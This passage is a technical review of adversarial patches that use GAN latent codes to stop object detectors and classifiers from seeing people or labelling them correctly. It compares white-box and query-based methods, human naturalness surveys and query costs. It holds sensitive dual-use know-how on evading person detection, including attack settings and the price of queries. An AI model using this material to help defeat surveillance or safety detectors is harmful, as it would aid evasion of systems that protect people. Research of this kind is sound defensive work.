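The result agrees with the reasoning behind the threshold, but it is weak evidence for the size of the effect because each norm has only one patch. The starting code alone can shift the AP by several percentage points, so part of the difference between the five patches may be due to chance. The ranking also shows only which patches people find more natural than others, so they may all look strange or all look acceptable.

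Hu and colleagues consider the trade-off inevitable. They argue that a detector trained on a large dataset has learned to ignore most naturally occurring distortions, so making a patch more natural brings it closer to what the detector ignores. This is plausible for a typical natural picture, but the attacker needs only one picture that works. People with a rectangular picture of a dog on their chest may also be rare in the training data, in which case the detector had little opportunity to learn to ignore such pictures.

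*DAP* (2024), which proposes a competing kind of patch, contains an independent test of the threshold. It repeats Hu and colleagues' method against YOLOv3 with thresholds of 1, 50 and 100, and with different random distortions during the search. The table gives the final AP in percent:

| Distortions during the search | $\tau = 1$ | $\tau = 50$ | $\tau = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.81 | 47.57 | 49.67 |
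| Noise | 52.55 | 48.51 | 49.60 |
| Noise and rotation | 54.05 | 50.44 | 49.99 |
| Noise, rotation and creases | 55.16 | 52.07 | 51.76 |

The patches looked more natural with a lower threshold, although this is the paper's own judgement and not that of independent raters. Lowering the threshold from 50 to 1 raised the AP by 3 to 5 points, a modest loss of attack strength that is about as large as the effect of the starting code. Raising it from 50 to 100 made no consistent difference. With StyleGAN, the AP was also nearly the same at both thresholds (44.42% and 44.87% without distortions). The search may seldom reach the limit of 50, or the picture may hardly change beyond it. In either case, a threshold of 50 appears too loose to control the patch's appearance.

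*DAP* also shows six patches from runs in which Hu and colleagues' method failed to produce a natural picture. One targeted YOLOv3, one Faster R-CNN and four YOLOv2, all with BigGAN and the class "dog". *DAP* doesn't give the number of successful runs, so the failure rate can't be calculated from it. *Diffusion to Confusion*, a later paper from Hu and colleagues' research group, states that existing patch methods usually need careful tuning to produce a patch that is both inconspicuous and effective.

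### Patches that turn black

Pavlitskaya and colleagues observed a particularly clear failure when they placed a patch at a fixed position in a street scene and tried to make YOLOv3 miss all the objects around it, not just the person underneath. Their two frozen generators were BigGAN, with the class "daisy", and DCGAN, a smaller and older design without class labels, which they trained on 1,385 photographs of single flowers. They describe no limit on the latent code.

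With DCGAN, the patch grew darker with each epoch, both at its original size of 64 × 64 pixels and when enlarged to 100 × 100. With BigGAN, the patch was completely black after 7,000 epochs, and the detector still missed the person to the patch's left. A black square is one of the usual control patches, so in this case the search had removed the picture that the generator was supposed to supply.

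Pavlitskaya and colleagues don't explain the darkening. Their loss may contribute to it, because it includes total variation with a weight of 0.01, and that term is lower for a black square than for any picture of a flower. Very large signals inside the generator could also darken the patch, because the last layer compresses its output into the range of displayable colours and moves extreme values to the ends of that range.

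They tried two remedies. The first, the "latent shift", mixes random values into the patch once per epoch, before the patch is placed in the photograph. They don't make clear whether the mixing applies to the latent code or to the pixels. If it applies to the code, as the name suggests, each mix pulls the code partway back towards the region used in training. The second remedy, taken from Thys and colleagues' pixel patches, multiplies the pixel values by random contrast factors between 0.8 and 1.2, then adds random brightness and noise, each between −0.1 and 0.1.

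| Remedy | DCGAN | BigGAN |
|---|---|---|
| None | Darkens with each epoch | Completely black after 7,000 epochs |
| Latent shift | Resembles noise; weaker attack | Flowers visible on a black background |
| Random contrast, brightness and noise | Still a flower after 5,000 epochs; slightly weaker attack | Flowers on a background like a field |

The latent shift made the results worse for DCGAN, and longer training didn't help. For BigGAN, it restored the flowers but not their background. Random pixel changes worked for both generators. With BigGAN, the detector still found one car near the patch after 7,000 epochs, with a confidence of 0.75, but missed that one too after 10,000.

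These results come from a single photograph. Pavlitskaya and colleagues also optimised universal patches on 1,101 photographs with the random pixel changes. BigGAN's patches still showed daisies, but DCGAN's flower became too distorted to recognise, although the same changes had kept its patch natural for the single photograph. The researchers attribute BigGAN's better pictures to its larger capacity.

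It isn't obvious why randomly varying the contrast and brightness should keep a patch from turning black, since neither restricts the latent code. Other distortions can make patches less realistic, so random distortions can't replace a limit on the code. Hu and colleagues found that blurring or partly covering the patch during the search often made the search unstable and the patches unrealistic, so they left both out of their other experiments.

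A longer search may also make the patch look less natural. If it does, an attacker could stop early and accept a weaker attack. Hu and colleagues use the patch from the last epoch, which gives the latent code the most time to drift.

Pavlitskaya and colleagues also tried training DCGAN and the patch together, so that the generator could adapt to the attack. The simplest version gave badly distorted patches that had no effect on nearby objects. With two generator updates per epoch, the patches remained flowers, though one changed from a dandelion at 2,000 epochs to a daisy at 4,000. They concluded that a frozen generator gives more natural patches. But they tried joint training only with DCGAN, because training BigGAN takes too much computing power. Comparing the best patches from each method therefore also means comparing a small generator with a large one.

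### What a class label and a classifier add

A class label narrows the image prior from all natural images to those of one subject. With BigGAN, the attacker can choose a dog, a penguin or a strawberry. Without a label, the subject can change during the search, as it did with DCGAN. According to the *Supplemental Materials for Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, the label guarantees a picture of the chosen class. The failed "dog" patches in *DAP* are counterexamples, perhaps because their latent codes had grown so long that the label had little influence.

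Lapid and colleagues ran into this problem. They found that their patches were often highly abstract, even though they used the same class-conditional generator. So they added a third term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{det}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{tv}} + \lambda_{\text{cls}}\,L_{\text{cls}}$$

To compute $L_{\text{cls}}$, they pass the patch to ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and penalise patches that it doesn't assign to the intended class. They set the weight $\lambda_{\text{cls}}$ to 0.1 or 0.2. The attacker needs a classifier for this but no access to the detector's weights.

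The paper doesn't give a formula for $L_{\text{cls}}$. If it is the usual negative logarithm of the class probability, raising the probability of "dog" from 10% to 90% lowers $L_{\text{cls}}$ by about 2.2 and, with a weight of 0.2, the total loss by 0.44. In a photograph of one person, hiding that person completely lowers the detection loss by at most about 1. The classifier can therefore influence the search substantially, at least while the patch still looks abstract. Once the probability is close to 100%, $L_{\text{cls}}$ can't fall much further, and the detection loss again has more influence.

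The norm threshold limits the latent code, whatever the picture looks like, while the classifier scores the picture itself. However, the classifier only estimates what the picture shows, not whether it looks natural, so a cartoon or a distorted photograph of a dog can also score highly. Classifiers can also be attacked, as Brown and colleagues' toaster patch demonstrated. A search that minimises $L_{\text{cls}}$ could in principle find an image that ResNet-50 assigns to the intended class but a person would not. The generator makes this harder because it can't produce arbitrary pixel patterns. Lapid and colleagues did not ask people to compare patches made with and without the classifier, so the size of its benefit remains unknown.

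### How people rate the patches

Hu and colleagues carried out two surveys with 24 participants each. In one, the participants saw three latent patches and twelve pixel patches from earlier work in random order and voted for every patch that looked natural to them. The other survey mixed six latent patches with six real images. The paper prints the scores of six pictures:

| Survey | Picture | Votes for "natural" |
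|---|---|---|
| With pixel patches | Pixel patch by Thys and colleagues | 8.3% |
| With pixel patches | Pixel patch from another group | 50.0% |
| With pixel patches | Latent patch | 66.7% |
| With pixel patches | Latent patch | 75.0% |
| With real images | Latent patch | 62.5% |
| With real images | Real photograph of a dog | 100.0% |

Of the 24 voters, 2 voted for the pixel patch by Thys and colleagues, while 16 and 18 voted for the two latent patches, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. The other pixel patch received 12 votes, only 4 fewer than the lower-scoring latent patch. That difference could be chance, because a 50% share of 24 voters has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. In the survey with real images, all 24 participants found the photograph natural, but 9 did not find the latent patch natural. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this gap and attribute it to the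 limits of the GANs of the time.

The paper gives scores for only two of the twelve pixel patches and three latent patches. The supplement shows the pictures used in both surveys but not the remaining scores, so the average score for each kind of patch is unknown.

Lapid and colleagues asked 40 people to rate nine patches from 1 to 7. Three were their own, three came from Hu and colleagues and three from Thys and colleagues. They told the participants that naturalness means "how authentic the image appears", with realistic scenes, lighting and structure. They then converted the average ratings to a scale from 0% to 100%:

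| Patches by | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Lapid and colleagues | 58%, 74%, 85% | 72% |
| Hu and colleagues | 54%, 100%, 25% | 60% |
| Thys and colleagues | 30%, 12%, 0% | 14% |

Lapid and colleagues probably rescaled the ratings so that the least natural of the nine patches scored 0% and the most natural 100%. Otherwise, all 40 people would have had to give one patch the lowest possible rating, 1, and another the highest, 7. If they did rescale the ratings, the scores are relative to this set of patches, and a score of 58% doesn't mean that people considered the patch natural.

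The survey supports the general claim that latent patches look more natural than pixel patches, but it doesn't establish which latent method is better. Hu and colleagues' three patches include the most natural of all nine and one that scored lower than a pixel patch. With so much variation, an average of three patches is weak evidence about the method as a whole. Lapid and colleagues also don't explain how they chose the patches from either competing method. The range from 25% to 100% fits the other evidence that the same generator and procedure can produce both convincing and unconvincing pictures.

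### From an isolated picture to a shirt

Both groups showed the patch by itself on a neutral background, but a passer-by sees it on a person. Many T-shirts carry an abstract print, so someone who rates a pixel patch as unnatural may still find nothing odd about a shirt with the same pattern. Conversely, a fairly realistic dog with five legs might go unnoticed at ten metres but attract attention at one. Hu and colleagues say they care about how conspicuous the patch is as well as how natural it looks, but their surveys asked only about naturalness. A more direct test would show viewers people wearing shirts with a latent patch, a pixel patch, an ordinary photograph of a dog and an ordinary abstract design, and ask whether anything struck them as unusual.

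The largest study of the question concerns cars instead of clothes. In *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) first reviewed 48 papers on physical attacks. Twenty claimed their attack was natural or stealthy, and 11 of those reported no experiment to support the claim. Only five tested it with people. According to the *Supplementary Materials for Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness* (2023), Hu and colleagues' paper is one of the five, so their small surveys are relatively thorough for the field.

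Li and colleagues then used a driving simulator to make 2,688 images of vehicles. Some vehicles were unmodified, some had harmless paintings and the rest carried patterns from five published attacks. The images varied in background, lighting, distance and viewing angle. Each of 126 participants looked at 320 images for 2.5 seconds apiece and rated their naturalness from 1 to 5, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The unmodified vehicles scored 3.93 on average. The most natural attack scored 2.77, even though several of the original papers had presented their attacks as natural.

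Naturalness ratings were higher at a greater distance and in brighter light, and changing the viewing conditions alone could raise them by up to 35%. Such a change could also reverse which of two attacks looked more natural. One attack that disguises its pattern as a natural image looked more natural overall than a rival, but less natural from certain angles and at a distance of 10 metres. A survey that shows each patch once, from the front and at full size, can't detect these reversals.

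The subject of the picture mattered too. Three of the attacks fit their pattern to a chosen image, originally a bird, a cartoon character and a smiley face. Replacing these with a cat improved the ratings by 5% to 8%. Li and colleagues suspected that people judge how well the picture suits the vehicle, and an additional survey supported this. If the same holds for clothing, the choice of class in BigGAN affects how natural the patch looks on a T-shirt as well as the quality of the image, because some subjects are more common on T-shirts than others. Participants also looked more at the vehicle itself when they found an attack unnatural. However, none of the five attacks searched a GAN's latent space, and the participants, unlike passers-by, knew that they were there to judge naturalness.

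Human ratings are slow to collect, so an automatic measure would be useful for comparing patches and as an extra term in the loss. Hu and colleagues suggested that a better measure of image quality could improve their patches beyond what clipping achieves. Li and colleagues tested 14 existing measures on their images by calculating each measure's rank correlation with the human ratings, which is 1 if the measure orders the images as people do and about 0 if there is no relationship. The best, SSIM, which compares an image with an undistorted reference, reached 0.46. Two versions of a measure designed for GAN images reached only 0.14 and 0.15. Li and colleagues suggest that adversarial patterns may also corrupt the features many of these measures rely on.

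A network trained on the study's own ratings and eye-tracking data reached 0.75 in the simulator, but only 0.43 on 504 real photographs. An attacker who added such a network to the loss would also optimise the patch against it, and could get a picture that scores well but doesn't look natural to people.

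## Searching the latent space without gradients

Hu and colleagues' attack needs the detector's weights. Lapid and colleagues removed this requirement in their Black-Box Naturalistic Patch (BBNP) attack. It also moves a latent code of the frozen BigGAN generator towards a lower loss, but it estimates the direction from the detector's outputs alone. Its main drawback is the number of queries to the detector, because the attacker has to try many patches to estimate each step.

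### One step of the search

BBNP uses an evolution strategy, a method that tries random variations of the current solution and moves towards the better ones. Starting from the current code $z$, one step works as follows:

1. Draw $n$ random vectors $\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_n$ from the standard normal distribution, each with as many coordinates as $z$.
2. Scale them by a constant $\sigma$ and add each one to $z$. This gives $n$ codes close to the current one.
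3. Generate a patch from each code, $P_i = G(z+\sigma\epsilon_i)$.
4. Paste each patch onto the people in the photographs, with random changes of rotation, brightness and size, and run the detector.
5. Compute a loss $L_i$ for each patch from the detector's confidence scores, the smoothness of the patch and the classifier term.
6. Multiply each random vector by its loss and average the results:

$$\tilde\nabla_z L = \frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i\,\epsilon_i$$

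7. Move $z$ a small step against this estimate, using Adam, and clip it to the norm threshold.

Two opposite perturbations show why the weighting works. Suppose that adding $\sigma\epsilon$ to the code gives a loss of 0.70 and subtracting it gives 0.60. The estimate is $(0.70\,\epsilon - 0.60\,\epsilon)/2\sigma = 0.05\,\epsilon/\sigma$. It points along $\epsilon$, the direction in which the loss rises, so the update moves the code along $-\epsilon$.

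The printed pseudocode mistakenly leaves the previous latent code out of the update. It sets the new code to $\alpha\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum F_i\epsilon_i$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $F_i$ the score of patch $i$, so every iteration would throw away the progress made so far. The previous code is included in the update formula elsewhere in the paper, $z^t = \pi(z^{t-1} - \alpha\tilde\nabla_z L)$, where $\pi$ is the clipping, and in the original algorithm from *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017). That algorithm maximises a reward, which may explain why the pseudocode has a plus sign where a loss needs a minus.

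BBNP estimates the gradient of the whole loss in this way, although only the detection term depends on the unknown detector. The attacker has access to the generator and the classifier, so could compute the exact gradients of the other two terms by backpropagation. This would remove some of the noise in the estimate without any extra queries.

### Why the number of coordinates matters

Salimans and colleagues describe the estimate as a randomised version of finite differences, the method of changing an input slightly and measuring how the output changes. Ordinary finite differences take two queries per coordinate, so one gradient requires 240 queries for a code of 120 numbers and 98,304 for the 49,152 pixel values of a 128 × 128 patch.

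An evolution strategy can use fewer queries, but its estimate is then less accurate. The error is easy to calculate if the loss is roughly linear near $z$ and the attacker subtracts the loss at $z$ itself from each $L_i$. With $d$ coordinates and a true gradient $g$, the estimate becomes

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(g^{\top}\epsilon_i)\,\epsilon_i$$

Its average is exactly $g$, but its average squared length is $\|g\|^2\,(n+d+1)/n$. The excess is noise in random directions. The cosine of the angle between $\tilde g$ and $g$, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle, is therefore about

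$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{n+d+1}}$$

Lapid and colleagues used up to 110 perturbations per step. The formula gives very different results for the two search spaces:

| Search space | Coordinates | Queries for one finite-difference gradient | Cosine with 110 perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN latent code | 120 | 240 | 0.69 |
| Pixels of the patch | 49,152 | 98,304 | 0.05 |

A step in latent space goes largely in the right direction, while a step in pixel space is almost perpendicular to that direction. To match the latent estimate in pixel space, the attacker would need about 45,000 perturbations per step.

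Subtracting the loss at $z$ matters in practice. If every patch scores close to 0.7 and the scores differ by only a few hundredths, the plain formula mostly adds up random vectors with a weight of 0.7, which cancel only on average. The pseudocode omits both this subtraction and the pairs of opposite random vectors that Salimans and colleagues use to reduce the noise, so the real estimate may be worse than the table suggests.

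The paper gives two inconsistent sets of sizes for the latent and pixel spaces. One is 120 latent numbers and 128 × 128 pixels, and the other is 128 latent numbers and 196,608 pixel values, which would be a 256 × 256 color image. The pixel space has about 400 times as many dimensions as the latent space by the first set and about 1,500 times as many by the second, and the argument holds either way.

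However, a large space does not always make a search slow. Salimans and colleagues point out that the difficulty depends on the intrinsic dimension of the problem. For example, duplicating every input of a linear model doubles its parameters without making it harder to fit. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) used the same kind of estimate to change the pixels of whole photographs. Their attack made the classifier InceptionV3 give the chosen wrong label for 99.2% of 1,000 images, with a median of 11,550 queries. But each attack had to work on only one image, while a universal patch has to work on many photographs, under random rotations and changes of brightness.

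### Results at 110,000 queries

Lapid and colleagues compared BBNP with five other black-box attacks on the INRIA photographs, at 110,000 queries (1,000 steps with 110 patches each). Each query evaluates one patch, averaged over the dataset, so the detector processes far more than 110,000 images. With 100 photographs per evaluation, it would process 11 million.

On Tiny-YOLOv3, a small version of YOLO, BBNP lowered the AP to 23.2%. The next best method, Sparse-RS, which makes random changes to the patch's pixels and keeps those that help, lowered it to 41.6%. Random search in latent space lowered it to 68.2%, and NES, the evolution strategy of Ilyas and colleagues, applied in pixel space, lowered it only to 77.7%.

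The other four detectors were Tiny-YOLOv4, YOLOv5s, SSD-L (a light version of SSD, another single-pass detector) and L-DETR. L-DETR is a transformer, a network that uses attention to weigh the parts of an image against one another. Lapid and colleagues found Tiny-YOLOv4 the easiest of the five to attack and L-DETR the hardest. The full comparison for SSD-L and L-DETR, with AP in percent, is:

| Attack | What it searches | SSD-L | L-DETR |
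|---|---|---|---|
| BBNP | Latent codes, with an evolution strategy | 37.2 | 57.3 |
| Latent-RS | Latent codes, at random | 61.9 | 87.0 |
| Sparse-RS | Pixels, with random changes | 64.0 | 82.2 |
| Square Attack | Pixels, with random squares | 62.8 | 86.3 |
| NES | Pixels, with an evolution strategy | 67.2 | 87.7 |
| RS | Pixels, at random | 67.4 | 88.7 |

SSD-L has an AP of only 72.4% on images without a patch, whereas the clean AP was 100% by construction in Hu and colleagues' evaluation. A low AP with a patch therefore partly reflects a weak detector. BBNP lowers SSD-L's AP by 35.2 percentage points, and pixel-space NES lowers it by 5.2.

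Four of the rows combine two search spaces with two search methods, so their effects can be separated. In pixel space, replacing random search with an evolution strategy lowers the AP by 0.2 points on SSD-L and 1.0 on L-DETR. In latent space, the same change lowers it by 24.7 and 29.7 points. Moving random search from pixels to latent codes lowers it by 5.5 and 1.7 points. So neither the small space nor the evolution strategy lowers the AP much alone on these two detectors. The small space helps because it makes the estimated gradient accurate enough to follow. The space matters more on YOLOv5s, where random search gave an AP of 53.5% in latent space and 73.6% in pixel space.

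The norm threshold may also explain why random latent search performs poorly. If that search draws its codes from the distribution used in training, it tests only ordinary generated pictures. BBNP can reach codes with much larger norms, where Hu and colleagues found stronger but less natural patches. A random search over codes with the same norms as BBNP's final ones would show how much of BBNP's advantage comes from the larger norms.

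The Sparse-RS results also complicate the case for latent codes, because Sparse-RS searches pixels and still beat random latent search by 26.6 points on Tiny-YOLOv3 and 4.8 on L-DETR. It keeps any change that helps and doesn't need an accurate gradient, so a large search space harms it less than it harms NES.

### Ablations

Lapid and colleagues varied the number of perturbations per step between 50 and 110. They expected larger populations to do better because the gradient estimate improves, but 70 and 90 gave the lowest loss, and the effect was small. They suggest that a noisier estimate makes the search explore more. The formula above gives a cosine of 0.69 at 110 perturbations and 0.61 at 70, so a large difference was unlikely. A population of 70 also needs 36% fewer queries than one of 110 for the same number of steps, so it is the better choice for an attacker who pays for queries.

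The choice of loss had a larger effect, but not on every detector. In the first version of the paper, minimising the product of objectness and person score hid 67.0% of people from Tiny-YOLOv3, compared with 21.9% for objectness alone. On Tiny-YOLOv4 the figures were 40.6% and 40.4%. Because each photograph in these experiments showed only one person, adding up the scores of all detected people, as BBNP does, amounts to much the same as taking the highest score.

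Larger values of $\sigma$, which spread the trial codes further from the current one, also improved the results. The paper contradicts itself about patch size. It first describes a larger patch as lowering the loss, as one would expect, but later describes smaller patches as more effective because they are compact.

### Transfer to other detectors

The table below gives the AP in percent on all five detectors for patches optimised on SSD-L and L-DETR. Pixel-space random search serves as a rough control because it lowers the AP very little, even on the detector it queries.

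| Optimised on | Attack | Tiny-YOLOv3 | Tiny-YOLOv4 | YOLOv5s | SSD-L | L-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD-L | BBNP | 48.7 | 50.1 | 46.3 | 37.2 | 76.7 |
| SSD-L | Sparse-RS | 70.4 | 43.6 | 84.5 | 64.0 | 82.5 |
| SSD-L | Random pixels | 72.8 | 70.3 | 85.4 | 67.4 | 88.3 |
| L-DETR | BBNP | 45.6 | 44.1 | 45.8 | 56.0 | 57.3 |
| L-DETR | Sparse-RS | 70.3 | 39.3 | 84.4 | 61.8 | 82.2 |
| L-DETR | Random pixels | 73.1 | 69.7 | 84.6 | 67.8 | 88.7 |

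BBNP's patches transfer well to YOLOv5s, where AP is about 39 points lower than with the random patches. The patch made for L-DETR lowers Tiny-YOLOv3's AP to 45.6%, close to the 41.6% that Sparse-RS achieved by querying Tiny-YOLOv3 directly. Transfer to L-DETR is weaker. The SSD-L patch lowers its AP by only 11.6 points compared with the random patch. Sparse-RS patches from both detectors transferred better to Tiny-YOLOv4 than BBNP's did.

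Lapid and colleagues report that patches optimised on Tiny-YOLOv4 transferred best to Tiny-YOLOv3 and YOLOv5s. This may be because similar detectors share weaknesses, but that can't explain why a patch made for a transformer works on the YOLO models.

### Does BBNP beat white-box attacks?

The comparison also included two white-box attacks. On L-DETR, AP was about 86% under both of them and 57.3% under BBNP. This is surprising, because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can and also has the exact gradient. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, treats such a result as a warning sign, because it often means that something is masking the gradient and that a better gradient attack would succeed more often.

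Attacks without gradients can sometimes do better than attacks with them. *Square Attack* (2019), which introduced the random-square method in the comparison, outperformed white-box attacks on two classifiers of handwritten digits trained to resist attack. Gradient attacks on such models may need thousands of restarts. But L-DETR has no defence, and other work shows that gradients are useful against its family of detectors. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024), the gradient attack PGD reduced the AP of one DETR model to 7.0% on the COCO dataset and 3.4% on KITTI. PGD changes the whole image slightly, so these results are weak evidence of how strong a patch could be. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) did test a patch, using a loss that makes it attract the attention of the whole network. DETR then failed to detect the remaining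 objects in the picture.

The two white-box attacks in BBNP's comparison ran with their default settings, which suggests that nobody tuned them for a transformer. Their results on L-DETR are worse than Sparse-RS's 82.2%, which was achieved without gradients, and less than 3 points better than random pixels. Most likely, both attacks failed on L-DETR. A fair test would adjust their learning rate and loss for this detector and run them from several starting points. It would also include BBNP's own loss, generator and threshold with exact gradients instead of estimated ones. If BBNP still did better, the noise in its gradient estimate might help it avoid poor solutions.

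### Confidence scores and the price of a query

BBNP needs the detector's confidence scores, though not its weights. Lapid and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that many commercial services return such scores. A surveillance camera normally returns nothing to the person walking past it, so the attacker would need access to the same detector through a service or a purchased copy, or would have to rely on a patch made with another detector also working on this one.

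Ilyas and colleagues measured what the loss of this information costs in their attacks on InceptionV3:

| Information from the classifier | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2,700,000 |

An attacker who sees only the predicted label, without probabilities, can add random noise to the image many times and count how often the wanted label appears. This count replaces the missing probability, but each estimate takes many queries. A universal patch might need fewer noisy copies, because the attacker can count how many people the detector still finds across all the photographs. That number changes only when a person's detection score crosses the detector's threshold, so it gives the search no direction at the start, when the patch hides nobody.

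Queries can also cost money. Ilyas and colleagues cite a commercial image service that charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 predictions. At that price, testing 110,000 patches on one photograph each would cost about $260, and testing each patch on 100 photographs would cost about $26,000.

### Later query-based attacks

MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, went back to optimizing pixels directly. Their attack, PatchBandit, makes a separate patch for each photograph. It chooses a promising location, improves the pixels with an evolution strategy and enlarges the patch only when progress stalls. An attack succeeds if the confidence in the photograph's most confidently detected class falls by at least 0.25 and ends at 0.10 or lower. PatchBandit succeeded on 77.5% of images with YOLOv5, 89.7% with Faster R-CNN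 and 59.1% with YOLOS, a transformer.

MohajerAnsari and colleagues claim that PatchBandit needs over three orders of magnitude fewer queries than BBNP's 110,000, based on a median of 49 calls for YOLOv5. But the median in their main results is 1,079 queries. The two figures are consistent if 49 is the number of iterations, with 22 queries per iteration and one at the start, since $22 \times 49 + 1 = 1{,}079$. The same formula converts the 8 "queries" for Faster R-CNN in one table into the 177 in another. PatchBandit would then need about 100 times fewer queries than BBNP. The two methods also perform different tasks, because BBNP uses its queries to find one patch for all photographs, while PatchBandit has to start again for each new photograph.

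PatchBandit nevertheless shows that an evolution strategy can work in a large pixel space. Its median patch for YOLOv5 covers 8.3% of the image, or 120 × 120 pixels in a 416 × 416 image. That is 43,200 values, nearly as many as in BigGAN's pictures. However, the task is easier because the patch has to work on only one photograph, and because the search favours locations on or near the object, where the patch may just cover it. The advantage of latent codes in BBNP's comparison may therefore apply mainly to universal patches.

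*ColorFD* (2026) shrinks the search space in another way, by using several small squares, each of a single colour, instead of a picture to attack detectors for aerial and satellite images. It needs no generator, but it also has no image prior to make the result look like a familiar object. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) searches a GAN's latent space without gradients by selecting and varying a population of codes, but it attacks image classifiers with complete generated images. It argues that gradient methods often struggle in latent space because it has many dimensions and no clear structure. Hu and colleagues' results are evidence against this as a general rule, at least when the exact gradient is available.

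Most newer patches that use a generator use a diffusion model. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes several that adjust a diffusion model's internal variables to lower a detector's confidence. Lapid and colleagues chose a GAN instead because it has a relatively small latent space and generates images quickly. Both advantages matter more when searching without gradients. Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model, represents a 512 × 512 image with 16,384 latent numbers. With 110 perturbations per step, the cosine between the estimated and the true gradient would be about 0.08, much closer to the value for pixels than to the value for BigGAN.

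## Patches against image classifiers and searches in deeper layers

A perfect search over a generator's pictures could never find a stronger patch than a perfect search over pixels. Every generated picture is also an arrangement of pixels, so if $S(P)$ measures how well a patch $P$ fools a given model,

$$\max_{z} S(G(z)) \le \max_{P} S(P)$$

But real searches rarely reach the maximum. A pixel search can get stuck on a mediocre patch, or find one that fools only the model it was optimised on. A generator could help by steering the search away from such patches. Attacks on image classifiers and face recognition systems provide evidence of both the limit and the benefit.

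### Flower patches

In *TnT Attacks! Universal Naturalistic Adversarial Patches Against Deep Neural Network Systems*, Doan, Xue and colleagues (2021) searched for pictures of flowers that make a classifier mislabel any photograph they appear in. They call these patches TnTs. They chose flowers because a flower on a T-shirt or a sticker arouses little suspicion. They trained their own generator, which takes a latent code of 128 numbers, on 945 flower photographs from Google Images.

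Their GAN is a WGAN-GP, a variant that is more stable to train. Its discriminator gives each image an unlimited score instead of a probability, and training solves

$$\min_G \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{x}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{z}[D(G(z))] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat x}\left[(\|\nabla_{\hat x} D(\hat x)\|_2 - 1)^2\right]$$

where $\hat x$ is a random blend of a real and a generated image. The last term, with weight $\gamma$, penalises the discriminator if its score changes too steeply or too gently between the two. Doan and colleagues print the formula with all the signs reversed, which would reward the discriminator for preferring generated images.

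To attack a classifier, they generate a flower, remove its background and paste the cut-out into the lower-right corner of each photograph. The classifier then assigns a probability $p(y)$ to every label $y$. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label will do, so the search lowers the probability of the correct label, $y_{\text{source}}$. A targeted attack needs one particular wrong label, $y_{\text{target}}$, and minimises

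$$L = -\log p(y_{\text{target}}) + \lambda \log p(y_{\text{source}})$$

The first term falls as the target becomes more likely, and the second falls as the correct label becomes less likely. With $\lambda = 1$, the loss is the logarithm of $p(y_{\text{source}})/p(y_{\text{target}})$. If the classifier gives the correct label 60% and the target 1%, the loss is about 4.1, and swapping the two probabilities changes it to −4.1. Doan and colleagues included the second term because it makes the search converge faster.

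Each update moves every coordinate of $z$ by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the loss, whatever the size of the gradient. After 20 updates, the search starts again from a new random code unless the patch has fooled enough of a batch of photographs and then of a separate validation set. (The printed pseudocode updates $z$ only after the inner loop, just before a new random code replaces it. The update presumably belongs inside the loop.)

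With these settings, each coordinate can move at most 0.2 from its starting value, and the whole code can move at most about 2.3. Two random codes are typically 16 apart. The method therefore tests many ordinary flowers and adjusts each one slightly, which probably helps keep them natural. Hu and colleagues' much longer search, by contrast, needs a norm threshold.

### Success rates and controls

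The main experiments used patches that cover 10% to 20% of the picture. Doan and colleagues optimised each one on a small sample from ImageNet and then pasted it into all 50,000 validation images. The success rate is the percentage of images that the classifier assigns to the target class:

| Target | Classifier | 100 images | 1,000 images | 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custard apple | VGG-16 | 96% | 93.6% | 94.14% |
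| Artichoke | Inception-V3 | 94% | 93.6% | 94.51% |
| Pineapple | WideResNet50 | 96% | 95.1% | 94.21% |
| Conch | WideResNet50 | 97% | 94.6% | 95.13% |

The small drop between the first and last columns shows that 100 photographs are enough to find a universal patch.

A patch of this size could cause errors by covering something important, but that explains very little of the 94% targeted success rate. As controls, Doan and colleagues pasted 256 plain coloured patches and 256 ordinary flower photographs into the same corner, each covering about 20% of the image. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the classifier was wrong 21.1% of the time without a patch, 24.85% with a coloured patch and 30.49% with an ordinary flower. These figures count every wrong label, so the rate for one target would be much lower.

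The controls don't rule out that the flowers resemble their targets. Three of the four targets in the table are plants, and an artichoke is a flower bud. Pasting in a photograph of the target at the same size would have shown how well resemblance alone works. But the method also works for less similar targets. It made a classifier label 90.12% of the small CIFAR-10 images as "car", and a face recognition network identify up to 97.28% of faces as Barack Obama.

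The patch's position has little effect on its success rate. With the conch patch in nine places, the rate on the 50,000 images ranged from 91.76% at the left edge to 96.52% in the upper-right corner. Doan and colleagues also report that moving the patch to the upper-left corner raised the rate from 92% to 99%, but that result comes from 100 images. On all 50,000, the same move raised the rate by only half a percentage point.

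Transfer was harder, and they tested it only for untargeted attacks. A patch made for WideResNet50 caused errors on 63% to 78% of images in five other classifiers. One made for SqueezeNet, a smaller and less accurate network, caused errors on 99% of images in SqueezeNet itself but only 36% in WideResNet50. These rates overstate the patches' effect because they include errors the classifiers would make anyway. Without a patch, WideResNet50 is wrong on about 21% of ImageNet images and SqueezeNet on about 42%.

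### Naturalness and printed flowers

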